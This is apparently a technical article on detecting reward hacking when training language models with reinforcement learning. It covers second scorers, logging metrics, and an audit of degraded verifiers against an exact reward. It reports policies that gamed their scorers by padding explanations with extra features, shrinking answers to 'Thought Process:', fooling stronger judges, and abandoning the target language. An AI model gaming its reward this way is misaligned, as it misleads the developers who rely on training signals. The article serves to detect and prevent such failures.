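During training, a developer can send a random sample of each checkpoint's responses to a stronger scorer that has no influence on the reward. If the training reward rises while the second score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward. Huang and colleagues used this method, with GPT-4o as the second scorer, to discover that their verifier had been hacked.

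The comparison works only if the second scorer doesn't share the fault. It must receive the policy's original text, because a better judge with the same 2,048-token limit has the same blind spot. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe policies trained against reasoning judges that learned to write answers that fooled the stronger reference judge too, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Reading a few of the highest-scoring responses by hand is a useful extra check, since it can catch obvious failures such as a response consisting only of "Thought Process:".

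### What to record during training

The average reward can hide most of the failures in the earlier sections. A few other quantities would have revealed them:

| Quantity | Earlier failure it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Share of responses cut off by the generation limit, next to overall reward | The filtered PPO runs in which almost every response ended up unfinished |
| Share of over-length inputs that the pipeline cuts | The reading experiment that cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to 482 |
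| Share of outputs and verdicts that a program can't parse | The search agent whose malformed calls crashed training, and the judges that lost their verdict format on long inputs |
| Share of dropped samples, by task difficulty | Composer's broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail |
| Reward by response length | The policy that shrank its answers to "Thought Process:" |
| Reward by language, with each language's share | The translation models that stopped writing in the target language |

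Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the share of cut-off responses, the lengths of finished ones, the average reward from each reward function, and the share of samples from groups in which every reward is the same. Its documented metrics don't include reward broken down by length or language, dropped samples, or inputs that the scorer shortened, so a developer has to add those.

A change in response length can reveal a problem very early in training. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), an early run rewarded a model for avoiding unsupported statements. Its responses became much shorter within a few steps, because shorter responses contain fewer unsupported sentences. The remedy was a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

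The share of cut-off responses also limits what a developer can conclude from the results. If a model gets a share a of all problems right and another share u of its responses is cut off, its accuracy without the length limit could be anywhere from a to about a + u. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) uses such bounds to compare GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Even if every cut-off response from the fine-tuned models had been right and every one from the GRPO models wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points on the main test. On unfamiliar kinds of problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses, so the paper draws no conclusion there.

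The same paper trained a model with a reward for format alone. Its average accuracy over eight sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. When the model always chose its most likely next token, accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%, while a reward for correctness raised it to 78.7%. A control run with a format-only reward takes a lot of compute, but it shows how much of an apparent gain comes from the parser.

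### An audit checked against an exact reward

Most studies can't measure exactly how wrong a scorer is because they have no perfect reward to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task that has one. A list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool call based on features such as the user's role and login status, and the policy must explain the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

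A set of features is a *minimal sufficient reason* if fixing those features settles the decision and no smaller subset would. If E is the set of features that an explanation cites and R contains every feature in any minimal sufficient reason, then

precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|

Recall is the share of the best-fitting minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites. The exact reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, three of which form the whole reason, has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so it earns about 0.55.

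Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this reward in seven ways:

- checking only the decision word;
- checking only whether the cited features are sufficient, which puts no price on extra ones;
- measuring recall without precision;
- misreading citations at random;
- merging similar features into one category;
- using outdated rules;
- asking a language model which features the explanation cites.

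The audit uses prepared explanations that are faithful, incomplete, padded with irrelevant features or wrong. It measures *selection error*, the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It also measures whether the verifier scores too high or too low on average. Neither measurement requires a policy, although the audit figures below were produced after the first training runs. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731.

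| Verifier | Selection error | Average scoring error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Merged categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
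| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency check, the policy learned to cite almost every feature. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter, so tracking response length would not have revealed the increase. When the scorer checked only the decision word, the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps because every response in the group earned the same reward. This problem would be visible in Hugging Face's log.

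Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the damage, meaning the loss of true reward compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with any difference in reward. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. By this measure, over-generous errors did 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones.

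The total damage doesn't show this difference. The recall-only check and 15% misreading had almost the same selection error, and the damage was 0.179 in the one run with the recall-only check and 0.193 and 0.223 in the two runs with misreading. The generous check looks worse only because half of its steps produced no update, so it did its damage in fewer steps. The comparison also confounds strictness with the type of error, because the strict verifiers with large selection errors misread citations at random, while the generous ones made systematic errors that a policy could exploit. Selection error predicts the harm fairly well in these runs, but the case for preferring strict verifiers is weaker than it looks from the 2.3 figure.

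A second implementation with two small models gave mixed support. The sufficiency check did some damage in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this gap, but none accounted for it. β was again larger for the generous errors, by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5).

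The setting is also narrow. An exact reward is possible only because the rules use a limited set of categories, and no model had more than about 4 billion parameters. The audit gave similar results on 14 real access policies, but the starting model already did so well on them that training had little room to improve it and no damage was measurable. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest average score on these policies, because citing nearly everything raised its recall to 0.965. Its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest, so a developer would have to check precision and recall separately to notice the padding.

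### Error rates that change with the policy

Gupta and Joshi warn that nearly all published error rates were measured on fixed outputs, whereas a policy's outputs keep changing. In one study they cite, the share of wrong responses that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. It had no reference answer, and the study did not involve reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that error rates also shift for verifiers with a reference answer.

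They propose that researchers who train against a verifier report, among other things:

- its version, settings and coverage, and the limit on a judge's output;
- its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, the share of invalid responses, and tests with deliberately misleading answers;
- a trusted reference reward next to the training reward, results from several random seeds, and both the best and the final checkpoint;
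- results for more than one family of models, for each category of problem, and for control runs with random and format-only rewards.

Measuring the error rates twice is the most useful of these steps because it would show whether a verifier gets worse as the policy changes. But the protocol doesn't cover the scorer's input limit, the share of inputs the pipeline shortened, or the samples the trainer dropped. Wen and colleagues could have followed all of it without revealing that their reward model never received the story.
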